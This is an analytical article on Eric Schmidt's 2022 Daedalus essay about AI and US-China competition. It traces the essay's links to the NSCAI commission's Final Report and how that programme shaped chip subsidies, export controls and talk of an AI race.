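# Eric Schmidt's "AI, Great Power Competition &amp; National Security" (Daedalus, 2022)

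## The essay and the commission behind it

*AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* is an essay by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on what artificial intelligence means for great power competition, the rivalry among the strongest states for military, economic and political advantage. It appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, on pages 288 to 298. Schmidt focuses mainly on the rivalry between the United States and China, with Russia second. He calls for a national strategy that would keep the United States ahead in AI and lower the risk of an uncontrolled war.

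James Manyika, who moved from the consultancy McKinsey to Google early in 2022, guest-edited the issue, *AI & Society* (2022), which contains twenty-five essays by other authors plus his own introduction and afterword. *Daedalus* publishes by invitation only. Manyika told Struntz (2022), in *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*, that he had looked for people at the frontier of their fields, including public officials, who would bring diverse views. Schmidt's essay shares a short section on national security with one by Ash Carter, a former secretary of defense. Schmidt's has six endnotes and no new research, and is best read as a position paper by someone who had just spent two years on the subject in an official post.

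Schmidt was still consulting data for the essay in January 2022, and according to an endnote, he wrote it before Russia invaded Ukraine that February. The issue came out in April, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several other contributors wrote about GPT-3 and the large language models of the day, but Schmidt did not mention these models.

### The commission

Schmidt was chief executive of Google and later executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary US government panel. In October 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit, to continue the commission's work, and he was chairing it when the essay came out. Most of the essay's policy proposals correspond to recommendations the commission had already made to Congress.

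Congress created the commission in the annual defence bill, the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which became law on 13 August 2018. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report, the law required the members to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security and defence. They also had to consider ethics, the risks of military use and trends in international cooperation. Still, their brief started from how the country should speed up AI and did not include asking whether it should.

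The commission had 15 members. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that members of Congress appointed twelve, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one person apiece, according to names Inside Defense took from congressional records. Mac Thornberry, the Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, picked Schmidt, who already headed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, picked Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who became vice chair.

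Four commissioners were serving executives of large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. With Schmidt, they made up five of the fifteen members. A looser count would also include Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who sat on a Google advisory board, and Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture fund. The remaining members came mostly from government, research institutes and universities.

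Inside Defense reported that the commission first met on 11 March 2019. It published an initial report that July and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and Congress wrote some of its recommendations into law before the final report was finished. The commission was also unusually open for a national security body, holding five public plenary sessions and posting more than 700 pages of drafts for comment.

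The commissioners approved the 756-page *Final Report* at the start of March 2021. The preface describes a consensus, which is nearly right, but VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Those chapters cover the Pentagon's digital foundations and federal money for AI research.

### What the Final Report argued

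The sixteen chapters are divided equally into two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, weapons, intelligence agencies and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers research funding, talent, chips, intellectual property and allies. Long "Blueprints for Action" accompany the chapters, and many include draft legislation that a congressional office could copy directly.

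The argument of Part I is mostly about speed. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners reasoned that people alone cannot keep up with AI-directed cyber attacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, so the defender needs AI as well. They wanted the US military to be ready for this by 2025. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest, and held that such weapons can be lawful if they have been properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. Instead, they proposed confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a treaty that rivals take to lower the risk of accidental war. They recommended that Washington state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, ask Russia and China to do the same, and set up talks with its competitors on how AI affects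 a crisis.

Part II rests on the commissioners' warning that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within ten years if current trends did not change. The evidence for this forecast was mixed. In NSCAI's chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners granted that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead. They inferred the danger from the pace of Chinese progress in language processing and facial recognition, heavy investment in start-ups, and government plans that Beijing was pursuing with more determination than Washington. They were troubled by the single-party authoritarian government behind Chinese research rather than by the research itself.

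They asked for a great deal of money in response. The main lines, from NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* at the back of the report, are these:

| Purpose | Recommended federal funding |
|---|---|
| AI research outside defence | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year |
| A new National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 |
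| Chip factories and chip research | $34 billion in all, across six programmes |
| Technology for the intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year, 2022 to 2032 |
| A new National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |

The funding lines overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The proposed National Technology Foundation, a sister agency to the National Science Foundation for work between the laboratory and the market, would have spent part of the AI research money. The commission labelled every figure an initial estimate.

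Two rounder figures circulated more widely. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment" and put the cost of reviving American chip manufacturing at "perhaps $35 billion". The second figure is the total for the six chip programmes, rounded up. The first equals the $32 billion and the $8 billion combined, so it is a yearly rate for the middle of the decade, although it looks like a one-off sum. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, also took it as annual spending, and put the Pentagon's AI research budget at the time at about $1.5 billion. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) gives a baseline of about $1 billion for civilian research in fiscal 2020, so the commissioners wanted a roughly thirtyfold increase in six years. Schmidt and Work foresaw "hundreds of billions"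 in federal spending after that, and compared it with Eisenhower's interstate highways.

A much smaller item was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared public pool of computing power and data for researchers outside the richest companies and universities. Congress had already ordered a task force to plan it, and the commission wanted $30 million a year to carry out the plan.

The commission set a target for chips as well as a budget. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China, each generation being a finer manufacturing process than the last. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips itself, and Schmidt and Work noted that most of the world's supply came from a single plant, 110 miles of water away from China. Chips also suited a policy of denial better than software did. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more,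 commission warns* (2021) reported Schmidt's view that a government can control exports of hardware far more easily than exports of algorithms, which spread across borders regardless.

### Promotion, protection and the limits of separation

Chapter 9, which ties the second half of the report together, is organised around pairing promotion with protection. Promotion means building up American technology through research money, talent and factories, and protection means keeping that technology from rivals, chiefly through export controls (legal limits on selling named goods or technology abroad) and government screening of foreign investment. The commissioners saw that the two can conflict. American chip designers and toolmakers earn part of their income in foreign competitors' markets, so a ban that hurts a rival may also reduce the income of the firms it was meant to protect. The commissioners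 therefore insisted on a careful order of steps. In the executive summary they called the recommendations actions that "must be taken together". *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), which put the programme to two House subcommittees on 12 March, softened this to actions that "work best when taken together".

The proposed strategy has four pillars:

- winning the competition for AI talent
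- promoting American innovation in AI
- protecting the American advantage
- leading a favourable international order for AI

The commission wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to run the national technology strategy, chaired by the vice president and managed day to day by a new assistant to the president. The council would settle disputes among the bodies that already advised the president on security, economics and science, but would not replace them. The commissioners thought no one had that job. They denied asking for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

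Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win" the AI competition with China, and the executive summary refers to a "race" to develop and deploy the technology. Critics later used the term "race framing" for describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. But the commissioners also wrote that the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon, and they did not treat China only as an opponent.

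In chapter 9, the commissioners wrote that the ties between the two countries' researchers, suppliers and markets were deep and often good for both sides, and that cutting them abruptly could do Americans serious harm. They rejected full separation and recommended "targeted disentanglement" in sectors critical to national security, as one part of a wider policy. The South China Morning Post led its coverage with this position in Klein's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, which reported that the commission urged head-on competition but not complete decoupling. The commissioners also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology, where the two sides would look for joint work on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and could raise complaints about particular uses of AI. NSCAI's blueprint for *A Strategy for Competition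 and Cooperation* (2021) puts the State Department in charge.

### The essay's other sources

The commissioners cited their own chairman, Schmidt, for the claim that American and Chinese research ties are deep and often beneficial. Their source was "Building a New Technological Relationship and Rivalry", his chapter in *COVID-19 and World Order*, a collection edited by Hal Brands and Francis Gavin and published in August 2020. Schmidt had therefore made the case against a full break with China before the fourteen other commissioners put their names to it. His 2022 essay takes from the same chapter a five-part prescription for how open or closed the technology relationship should be. The prescription includes what the essay's abstract calls selective decoupling, which means cutting particular technology links for security reasons and keeping the rest.

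Two other parts of the essay come from *The Age of AI* (2021), which Schmidt wrote with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. One is the opening discussion of network platforms, which are digital services, such as search engines and social networks, that gain value as more people use them. Network platforms have no comparable place in the commission's executive summary. The other is the discussion of how rival states might limit military AI through arms control or, failing that, confidence-building measures.

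Schmidt footnoted the *Final Report* only once, for its finding that the same machine learning that changed business is now changing intelligence and statecraft. But his passage on microelectronics, which calls for a two-generation lead over China, follows the report's executive summary almost word for word.

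## What Schmidt argues

In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), Schmidt argues that AI now drives both economic and military strength, so he wants a single national strategy for the next decade to cover both. The paper starts with commerce, then discusses cyberattack, conventional war and nuclear weapons, and ends with ties to China and domestic policy.

### Platforms a country cannot do without

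Schmidt bases his commercial argument on how network platforms grow. People join the few that already have the most users, which reduces competition. Because these platforms operate across borders, many countries rely on ones that foreign companies design and host, so their access and updates depend partly on foreign regulators. A successful platform also comes to support other businesses and even critical infrastructure, until the country can hardly do without it. A rival government could then threaten to withdraw the service in a crisis. It could also gain influence without any threat, since AI helps a platform's operator learn about a country's citizens and steer them.

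Schmidt calls this ability "hypothetical". He does not claim that any government has used a platform this way, and he names no platform, Chinese or American. He does report that the United States had begun to restrict some foreign platforms at home and some technology exports, and that China had barred exports of its sensitive technology. He also reports that Chinese platforms dominated their own region and that some led world markets.

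Schmidt asks who designs a platform's AI and under what rules, how it affects social norms, and who sees the information it generates. He does not say what to do if the answers are bad. But according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, a group that included him argued in 2021 that banning a Chinese platform should be a last resort, because Beijing could retaliate. The group preferred accepting dependence on a platform that met certain requirements, negotiating concessions with Beijing, or reducing the risk by technical means.

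Arun Teja Polcumpally, a technology policy analyst in New Delhi, wrote in *AI and Great Power Competition* (2023) that Schmidt's worry about foreign platforms shaping American lives might look paradoxical, given his close ties to Google. Most of the world could raise the same worry about Google. Schmidt partly concedes this by describing dependence on foreign platforms as a problem for many nations. He also remarks that antitrust action against the big American platforms may conflict with the pursuit of strategic preeminence. He does not say which should take priority, but if scale brings geopolitical strength, his argument gives the largest American firms a reason to stay large.

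Schmidt argues that other countries still have choices. Europe has good companies, universities and regulators but no global platform, partly because its many languages and separate national rules make it hard to grow one. He expects France and Germany to guard their independence, and the post-Soviet members of the European Union to side more readily with Washington. India could support its own platforms with its engineers and home market, or it could take a leading place in a bloc. If such blocs harden, their users could end up in "separate realities", each with AI that has developed differently.

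### Who is ahead

Schmidt compares national strengths using the Global AI Index, for which the British news company Tortoise Media scored countries on 143 indicators covering talent, infrastructure, research, government strategy and commercial activity. The United States ranked first overall and China second, both far ahead of the other countries. The American lead was widest in talent, where the US score was five times China's. India ranked second in talent, although its overall score was much lower than China's. Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and France also scored higher than China in talent. The next tier of the overall ranking consisted of about ten countries, all American allies or partners.

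Schmidt argues that the United States should keep attracting and retaining the best researchers and should build AI partnerships with the countries in that next tier. Both recommendations follow from the numbers, but his forecast that China could overtake the United States within a decade does not. The forecast repeats the commission's, and he gives no source for it. He calls the index a snapshot, which cannot show who is catching up, but he offers no trend data in its place. He also writes that only these two countries have the money, companies, talent and innovation system to lead the world. China trailed at least seven others on talent, though his claim is about the combination rather than any single item.

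### Danger at three levels of conflict

The techniques that advertisers use to analyse consumers also help governments carry out espionage, coercion and tailored disinformation without going to war. Schmidt is most concerned about personal data. An adversary who knows someone's finances, health and daily routine could build a model of that person and use it to influence them. He wants the government to identify the most sensitive kinds and combinations of data and set clear policies for protecting them.

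He also expects malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and adds that such malware already makes up the vast majority of malicious program files. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* put the figure at more than 90%, citing a 2018 report from the security firm Webroot, but that figure doesn't show that AI was behind the malware. Schmidt's better example is NotPetya, the 2017 Russian attack that did billions of dollars of damage worldwide with only basic automation. A weapon that learned as it spread could go further beyond its targets.

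Schmidt also warns that if attacks come too fast to examine, a government may build a system that scans for them and strikes back on its own, perhaps before an attack has happened. He calls this automated preemption and expects it to strain the laws and policies that now guide such decisions. To counter cyberattacks, he proposes automated AI defences across many systems.

In conventional war, commanders can partly predict how their human opponents will reason, and can warn or deceive them. An AI system that flies an aircraft or looks for targets may not react to a signal or a feint, and it acts faster than people can think. Even its owners may not know what it will do, and when two such systems meet, neither side can predict the result. Fighting could escalate because a system fails, opposing systems interact in unexpected ways, or a person or machine misreads the other side. Faster fighting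 also leaves people less time to de-escalate.

Schmidt took this list of causes largely from the commission. *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the law and security site Just Security, recounts nearly the same factors from the *Final Report* and adds that the commissioners could have said more about what unpredictable weapons mean for civilians. That criticism applies more strongly to Schmidt's essay, which does not mention civilians.

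Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after being hit. Countries protect that ability by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on land. If AI made those forces easier to find, a country could no longer be sure that enough of them would survive a first strike, which would weaken the mutual vulnerability that makes deterrence stable. Schmidt says some of these concerns are still largely theoretical.

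### Why military AI is hard to limit

Schmidt wants rivals to explore limits on the most destructive and unpredictable kinds of military AI even while they compete. The limits would have to bind both sides, so each would need some way to check the other's compliance. Nuclear weapons are easier to verify because inspectors can count warheads and know their yields. An AI system's abilities keep changing, and once someone has trained it, others can copy it and run it on fairly small machines. With present technology, it is difficult or impossible to detect such a system or to prove that a country has none. A system can also move fairly easily from reconnaissance to targeting to killing. Nuclear diplomacy is still incomplete after more than half a century, and Schmidt expects diplomacy over military AI to be harder.

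Schmidt's proposals are modest. He would try some form of arms control, or confidence-building measures if that is too ambitious. Talks with China or Russia would begin with each side learning, in general terms, what the other is doing, and would work towards a shared vocabulary and a sense of each other's red lines. He repeats the commission's call for a public pledge that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks the timing is good because nuclear states have only begun to bring AI into their strategy. He also calls for research on verification and efforts to slow the spread of AI weapons.

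Nobody can check whether a country is keeping the nuclear pledge. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners admitted this but gave a reason for making the pledge anyway, a reason Schmidt leaves out. They compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something harmful because it expects the other to. A government that trusts its rivals to keep humans in charge has less reason to build a risky automatic launch system. This works only where fear of rivals is the motive. The commissioners conceded in a footnote that it would probably not sway leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

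Schmidt sounds more open to agreements in the essay than he did as chairman of the AI commission, though the change is mostly one of tone. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commissioners opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons because they thought Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". The essay doesn't make that judgment, but it doesn't propose a ban either, and the commissioners had also wanted research on verifying future agreements.

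### How open to be with China

The essay's answer on China comes in five parts. Schmidt would have the United States:

1. deliberately cut specific links that create unacceptable vulnerabilities, for instance in areas with clear security and military uses
2. continue joint research that brings both countries significant benefit
3. continue trade between the two technology sectors
4. collaborate more on scientific problems that both countries share
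5. spend more federal money on research and development, to help the country win platform competitions

Only the first item calls for separation, which is consistent with Schmidt's 2020 argument against a full break with China. He argues that some separation is necessary because Chinese companies that came to dominate platforms abroad could harvest their users' data, and Beijing could extend parts of its domestic system of control to other countries.

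It is hard to decide what falls under the first item. In April 2022, the month the essay came out, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2022) published an objection to formulas of this kind. It called partial separation that spares American interests the right aim but "pretty vague", because it could mean cutting 15% of technology ties or 85%. Schmidt wrote the foreword to Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), a Carnegie report offering a strategy for this problem. The test in his own essay is military and security use, which does not settle the hard cases. The commissioners noted in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* that many of the AI components that matter most to national security are also common in civilian business. They also warned that the Commerce, Treasury and State departments lacked the technical staff to design and enforce good controls. Schmidt recommends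 "targeted tools" such as export controls and investment screening without mentioning that shortage.

### The programme at home

Schmidt says American companies move faster and more globally than any government can. But he thinks they cannot match China's resources or make the nationwide investments the competition requires. He therefore wants a "hybrid approach" that aligns government and industry more closely and gives the federal government a more assertive role than it has had in recent decades. He does not say what the companies would owe the government in return.

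Schmidt's two examples are NAIRR, the shared research pool that the commission had backed, and microelectronics. He worries that a hostile government or a natural disaster could interrupt the supply of chips from abroad, especially from Taiwan, while China is spending heavily to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. To keep the United States "at least two generations ahead", he proposes continued funding and incentives so that the country has several domestic sources of cutting-edge chips.

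Those subsidies would make the supply safer, but the size of a lead also depends on how fast China moves. In NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the commissioners wanted Washington to agree with the Netherlands and Japan on a presumption against selling China high-end lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. They said export controls should slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries. Schmidt's essay doesn't mention that the commission's plan included slowing China down.

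### What Schmidt kept from the Final Report

The essay and the *Final Report* share a diagnosis, and the wording overlaps in more places than the chip passage. Schmidt's call for substantial changes in how the country thinks about data security comes almost verbatim from the commission's chapter on emerging threats. The larger differences are in the remedies:

| Subject | *Final Report* | Schmidt's essay |
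|---|---|---|
| Federal money | Itemised budgets | More spending, with no sums |
| Talent | Visa and green card reform, fellowships, a digital service academy | The need to attract and keep talent, with no measures |
| White House | A Technology Competitiveness Council | Not mentioned |
| Military readiness | Ready for AI by 2025 | No deadline |
| Reliability | More testing and research on AI security | A warning about unreliable systems |
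| Civil liberties | Oversight and redress for government use of AI | Not mentioned |
| Allies | A technology coalition and a joint research institute | Partnerships, with no named body |

The strangest gap is on talent. Schmidt reads the index as showing that talent is the main American advantage, and the commission had already listed ways to keep it, but neither of his two domestic examples deals with immigration or education. His additions are mostly the material on platforms and on the choices open to Europe and India. Leaving out the institutional detail makes the essay easier to read but harder to act on.

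Schmidt pairs promotion with protection, although the phrase "promotion and protection" is the commission's and does not appear in the essay. His five-part list puts cutting risky links beside spending on research, and he later writes that decoupling is also about "revitalizing America's own productivity". He asks for export controls and investment screening on one page and for public investment in innovation on the next. He omits the commissioners' warning that promotion and protection can work against each other.

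Schmidt's essay frames the competition with China as a race in most respects, though it never uses the word. The commissioners had used it in their executive summary. In their letter, Schmidt and Work had used it only for racing "together with partners" towards goals such as vaccines. In the essay, Schmidt writes that the United States must "win", "stay ahead" and avoid "falling behind", and that China could "overtake" it. But he describes no breakthrough that would settle the competition for good, and he writes of winning only in platforms and technology. In the military passages he writes about managing a rivalry.

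### Where the argument strains

That division helps with the most serious tension in the essay. Schmidt warns that militaries may rush unreliable, poorly understood systems into service, but he also urges the country to stay ahead of a fast-moving rival. He could answer that he wants it to lead in research, chips and platforms, which it can do while fielding weapons slowly. His call for reciprocal limits supports that answer. But he also writes that all the competitors' security agencies are adopting AI, and his account of automated preemption describes how fear of being too slow pushes governments to hand decisions to machines. A general who reads that China may soon be ahead has a reason to hurry. The commission at least paired its 2025 deadline with a testing programme, but Schmidt leaves out both.

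He also predicts that AI will be "ubiquitously acquired, mastered, and employed", which is hard to reconcile with a strategy for keeping a lasting lead. The essay's answer is that creating a sophisticated AI system takes a great deal of computing power, while copying or running one generally does not. A country with the best chips and researchers could therefore keep producing the newest systems while older ones spread, and network effects could protect its platforms even after rivals had learned the technology. This explains the chip policy and the commercial strategy, but it does less for military security, because a weapon that others can soon copy gives only a temporary lead that has to be regained each time.

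Schmidt offers little evidence for such large claims. He cites four works, three of them by himself or the commission he chaired. The only outside source is the Global AI Index. Polcumpally called the essay a "crisp version" of *The Age of AI* and observed that it has no scientific method, which an academic journal would normally expect. Schmidt is open about the borrowing, and the commission's chapters have long notes citing outside research, so a determined reader can trace many of the claims. But citing himself and the commission adds no independent support, least of all for his forecast about China.

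Finally, Schmidt does not discuss AI that escapes human control and pursues aims nobody gave it. He comes close when he writes that the makers of an AI weapon may not know how powerful it is, that cyber weapons may adapt and spread beyond their targets, and that strategy may become too complicated for people to understand. Some of his remedies, such as research on verification and human authority over nuclear weapons, would also help against that danger. But in each of his examples, a state builds the system to use against another state, and the harm comes from error, speed or misunderstanding between them. He does not consider whether the country that stays ahead could lose control of its own most capable systems.

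## How the programme reached US policy and talk of an AI race

There is little evidence that Schmidt's essay was itself influential. One of the few extended responses, Polcumpally's 2023 summary, treats it mainly as a statement of Schmidt's realist view that states put their own interests first. Writers who trace Schmidt's influence usually cite his other work. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical history of the subject, cites the *Final Report*, SCSP and *The Age of AI*, but not the essay. When the essay appeared in April 2022, much of the commission's programme was already law or before Congress, so the evidence of influence concerns the report and Schmidt's personal advocacy.

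Schmidt's own advocacy is hard to separate from the commission's work. When Schmidt (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about a week before the commissioners approved their report, he said he was speaking for himself but drawing on the commission's work. He was often blunter outside the commission. The essay avoids the word "race", but Allison and Schmidt, in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, called AI "a race the United States can and must win". The essay also leaves open whether antitrust action should yield to the contest with China, but Schmidt told Axios that same spring that antitrust was "a domestic issue" and that the real issue was to compete against China and win.

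### From recommendation to law

The best-known measure of the commission's success comes from *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt in the business magazine The Wire China. Northrop (2022) reported there that 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission had become law by June 2022. Most were probably clauses in larger bills, since the commission meant its drafts to be used that way. Northrop does not list them, so it is unclear from the number how much they mattered or how many Congress would have passed anyway.

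It is still a high count for an advisory panel, and the way the commission worked helps explain it. NSCAI's executive director wrote in his letter that members of Congress and their aides had worked closely with the commission, and that government agencies had lent it civilian and military staff. Some of the offices that would have to act on the report had therefore helped with the commission's work. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that most government reports "go on a shelf" and that this one had not. Paul Lekas, who had worked for the commission, credited it with redirecting the conversation about AI towards geopolitics. Congress had not named China in the commission's instructions, but the *Final Report* mentions it more than 600 times.

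The largest law to match the programme is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. The commission had asked for about $35 billion. Northrop wrote that the commission's report had heavily influenced the China competition bill that Congress was then negotiating, and the act grew out of that bill. The push for chip subsidies was already under way when the report added detail and another bipartisan endorsement. In March 2021, Reuters reported that the commission's proposals overlapped with $37 billion in measures that President Biden had promised to support a week earlier (*US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, The Financial Express).

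Other parts of the programme fared worse. The commission wanted $8 billion a year for defence AI research. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request was about $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. The commission's figure and the Pentagon's may not cover quite the same spending, but that would not explain such a large gap. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised a large rise in federal money for basic science, but Congress had to appropriate the money separately before anyone could spend it.

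The origins of NAIRR, the shared research pool that Schmidt used as an example in his essay, are disputed. Schmidt called it a recommendation of the commission, but according to the AI Now Institute, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI credits itself with the idea, and its directors were arguing for a national research cloud in March 2020. NAIRR moved slowly, and in September 2022 the White House still described it as "potential". The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, with computing power from government facilities and from companies including Microsoft and Nvidia.

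AI Now had warned against an arrangement much like this in a 2021 submission to the government's NAIRR task force. It objected that the plan relied on partnerships with industry and that the government would end up licensing infrastructure from the companies whose dominance NAIRR was supposed to offset. The Stanford institute's director thought this was sensible because the cloud companies already spent huge sums keeping their systems up to date. Researchers who can't afford computing benefit either way, but a pool supplied by the largest firms does little to reduce dependence on them.

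### SCSP and the people around Schmidt

When the commission closed on 1 October 2021, about a dozen of its staff moved to SCSP, including Yll Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director and now ran SCSP. Robert Work, the commission's former vice chair, joined the board of advisers, as did Mac Thornberry, the congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission. Schmidt took the idea for SCSP from the Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger had run for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s in response to the Cold War. SCSP had much the same leaders and aims as the temporary public commission, but it was a lasting private body without a mandate from Congress.

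SCSP also based advice to governments on a commercial argument that appears in Schmidt's essay but not in the *Final Report*. In its September 2022 report, SCSP argued that network effects and the cost of switching make technology platforms a source of national power, so governments have to act quickly and at scale. The argument may not have come from the essay, since *The Age of AI* contains the same argument and Schmidt chaired SCSP.

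In the summer of 2020 Schmidt also assembled the China Strategy Group, whose experts wrote a technology strategy for the next administration. Two of its members, Elizabeth Economy and Jason Matheny, later joined the Biden administration. Matheny had also been one of the fifteen commissioners. Politico reported in March 2022 that more than a dozen people in the White House science office had past ties to Schmidt, and that his philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, was indirectly paying two of the office's employees. These connections gave Schmidt access to government, but they are not enough to show that he changed a decision.

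### From a two-generation lead to the largest possible

The chip controls of October 2022 allow a closer look, because Schmidt and the commission had both set a benchmark and the government publicly dropped it. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at an SCSP summit and congratulated the organisation on its new report. The text released by the White House sets out four pillars that closely resemble the ones in the commission's chapter 9:

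| The commission, 2021 | Sullivan, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Win the competition for AI talent | Nurture top science and engineering talent |
| Promote American innovation in AI | Invest in the science and technology ecosystem |
| Protect the American advantage | Protect technology advantages |
| Lead a favourable international order for AI | Deepen alliances and partnerships |

Sullivan said this followed a vision he had laid out in a speech at the commission the year before. The two programmes clearly shared an outline, though the headings are general enough that another strategist could have reached them independently.

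On chips, Sullivan went further than his hosts had. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Reuters described this standard as a longstanding regulatory practice that the commissioners wanted to turn into formal policy. Under it, when the leading factories reach a new generation, China can buy equipment for a generation that had been off limits, so its industry advances at a fixed distance behind.

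Sullivan said that for advanced logic and memory chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under that aim no lead is ever large enough, and officials have a reason to keep the limit fixed as the technology advances. A larger lead is consistent with Schmidt's "at least two generations", but he proposed to secure it mainly through domestic factories and funding.

Sullivan's reasons were partly new. He argued that certain technologies are so fundamental that a relative advantage is no longer enough. He also pointed to that year's US and allied restrictions on Russia, which he said had left it using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He thought the restrictions showed that export controls could harm an adversary and wear down its forces, as well as keep a rival from gaining technology. Schmidt could not have drawn that lesson, because he finished the essay before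 Russia invaded Ukraine.

The new controls came three weeks later, on 7 October. According to *High Technology Competition*, they banned selling China advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and advanced chipmaking equipment. They also limited how Americans could help China develop its chip industry and covered foreign-made products that used American technology. Earlier measures had mostly targeted particular firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the new rules a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI.

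The commission had helped prepare the way for the October rules by recommending tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. But it wanted the United States to act with the Netherlands and Japan, and its blueprint on technology protection said controls must "not supplant investment and innovation". One of its officials told Reuters that the first way to protect the American lead was "to run faster". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that the October rules were unilateral. They also aimed to hold China back.

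Accounts of who designed the rules connect them only partly to Schmidt. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to people who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and at the White House science office, naming Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny connects the group to the commission, but the research centre seems to be the stronger link between them. Transformer and The Cairo Review both report that the policy drew on fear that China would be first to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Schmidt's essay does not discuss that possibility, so the rules rested partly on an argument he had not made there.

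### Two histories of the race story

Talk of an AI race was common before the commission had published much. In July 2019, the month of its initial report, The Intercept (2019) mocked the constant warnings that China would "beat us there" and objected that nobody had explained where "there" was.

AI Now's history describes how talk of an AI race grew from an occasional talking point into an institutional position, and it gives Schmidt a large part. It presents the commission and SCSP as one continuous project that joined government, the military and the technology industry, but it focuses more on how companies used the argument. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby group whose members included Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook argued in a paper that antitrust bills threatened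 national security. Former defence officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the largest technology firms.

The *Final Report* only partly fits this account. AI Now acknowledges that the commissioners themselves called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness, but complains that later proposals kept the demand for public money and dropped most of the concern about concentration. SCSP also recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" without specifying them, which AI Now criticised. In his 2021 order on competition, Biden rejected the antitrust argument outright, so appeals to an AI race did not always succeed.

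The second history is *When the Chips are Down* (2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The Transformer article draws on it and shares an author with it. The history starts with China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, then follows technology executives, defence contractors and the Pentagon as they raised alarm about it. Schmidt first appears in 2021 as chair of a commission "stacked with industry insiders". Later he and SCSP appear with the Georgetown centre and RAND, a policy research institute, as part of a group that shaped Biden's policy.

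That seems a fairer measure of him than AI Now's, because it includes many people who had their own reasons to warn about China. Sam Altman, for example, told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. Transformer is not neutral either. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which funded both RAND and the Georgetown centre when it was called Open Philanthropy.

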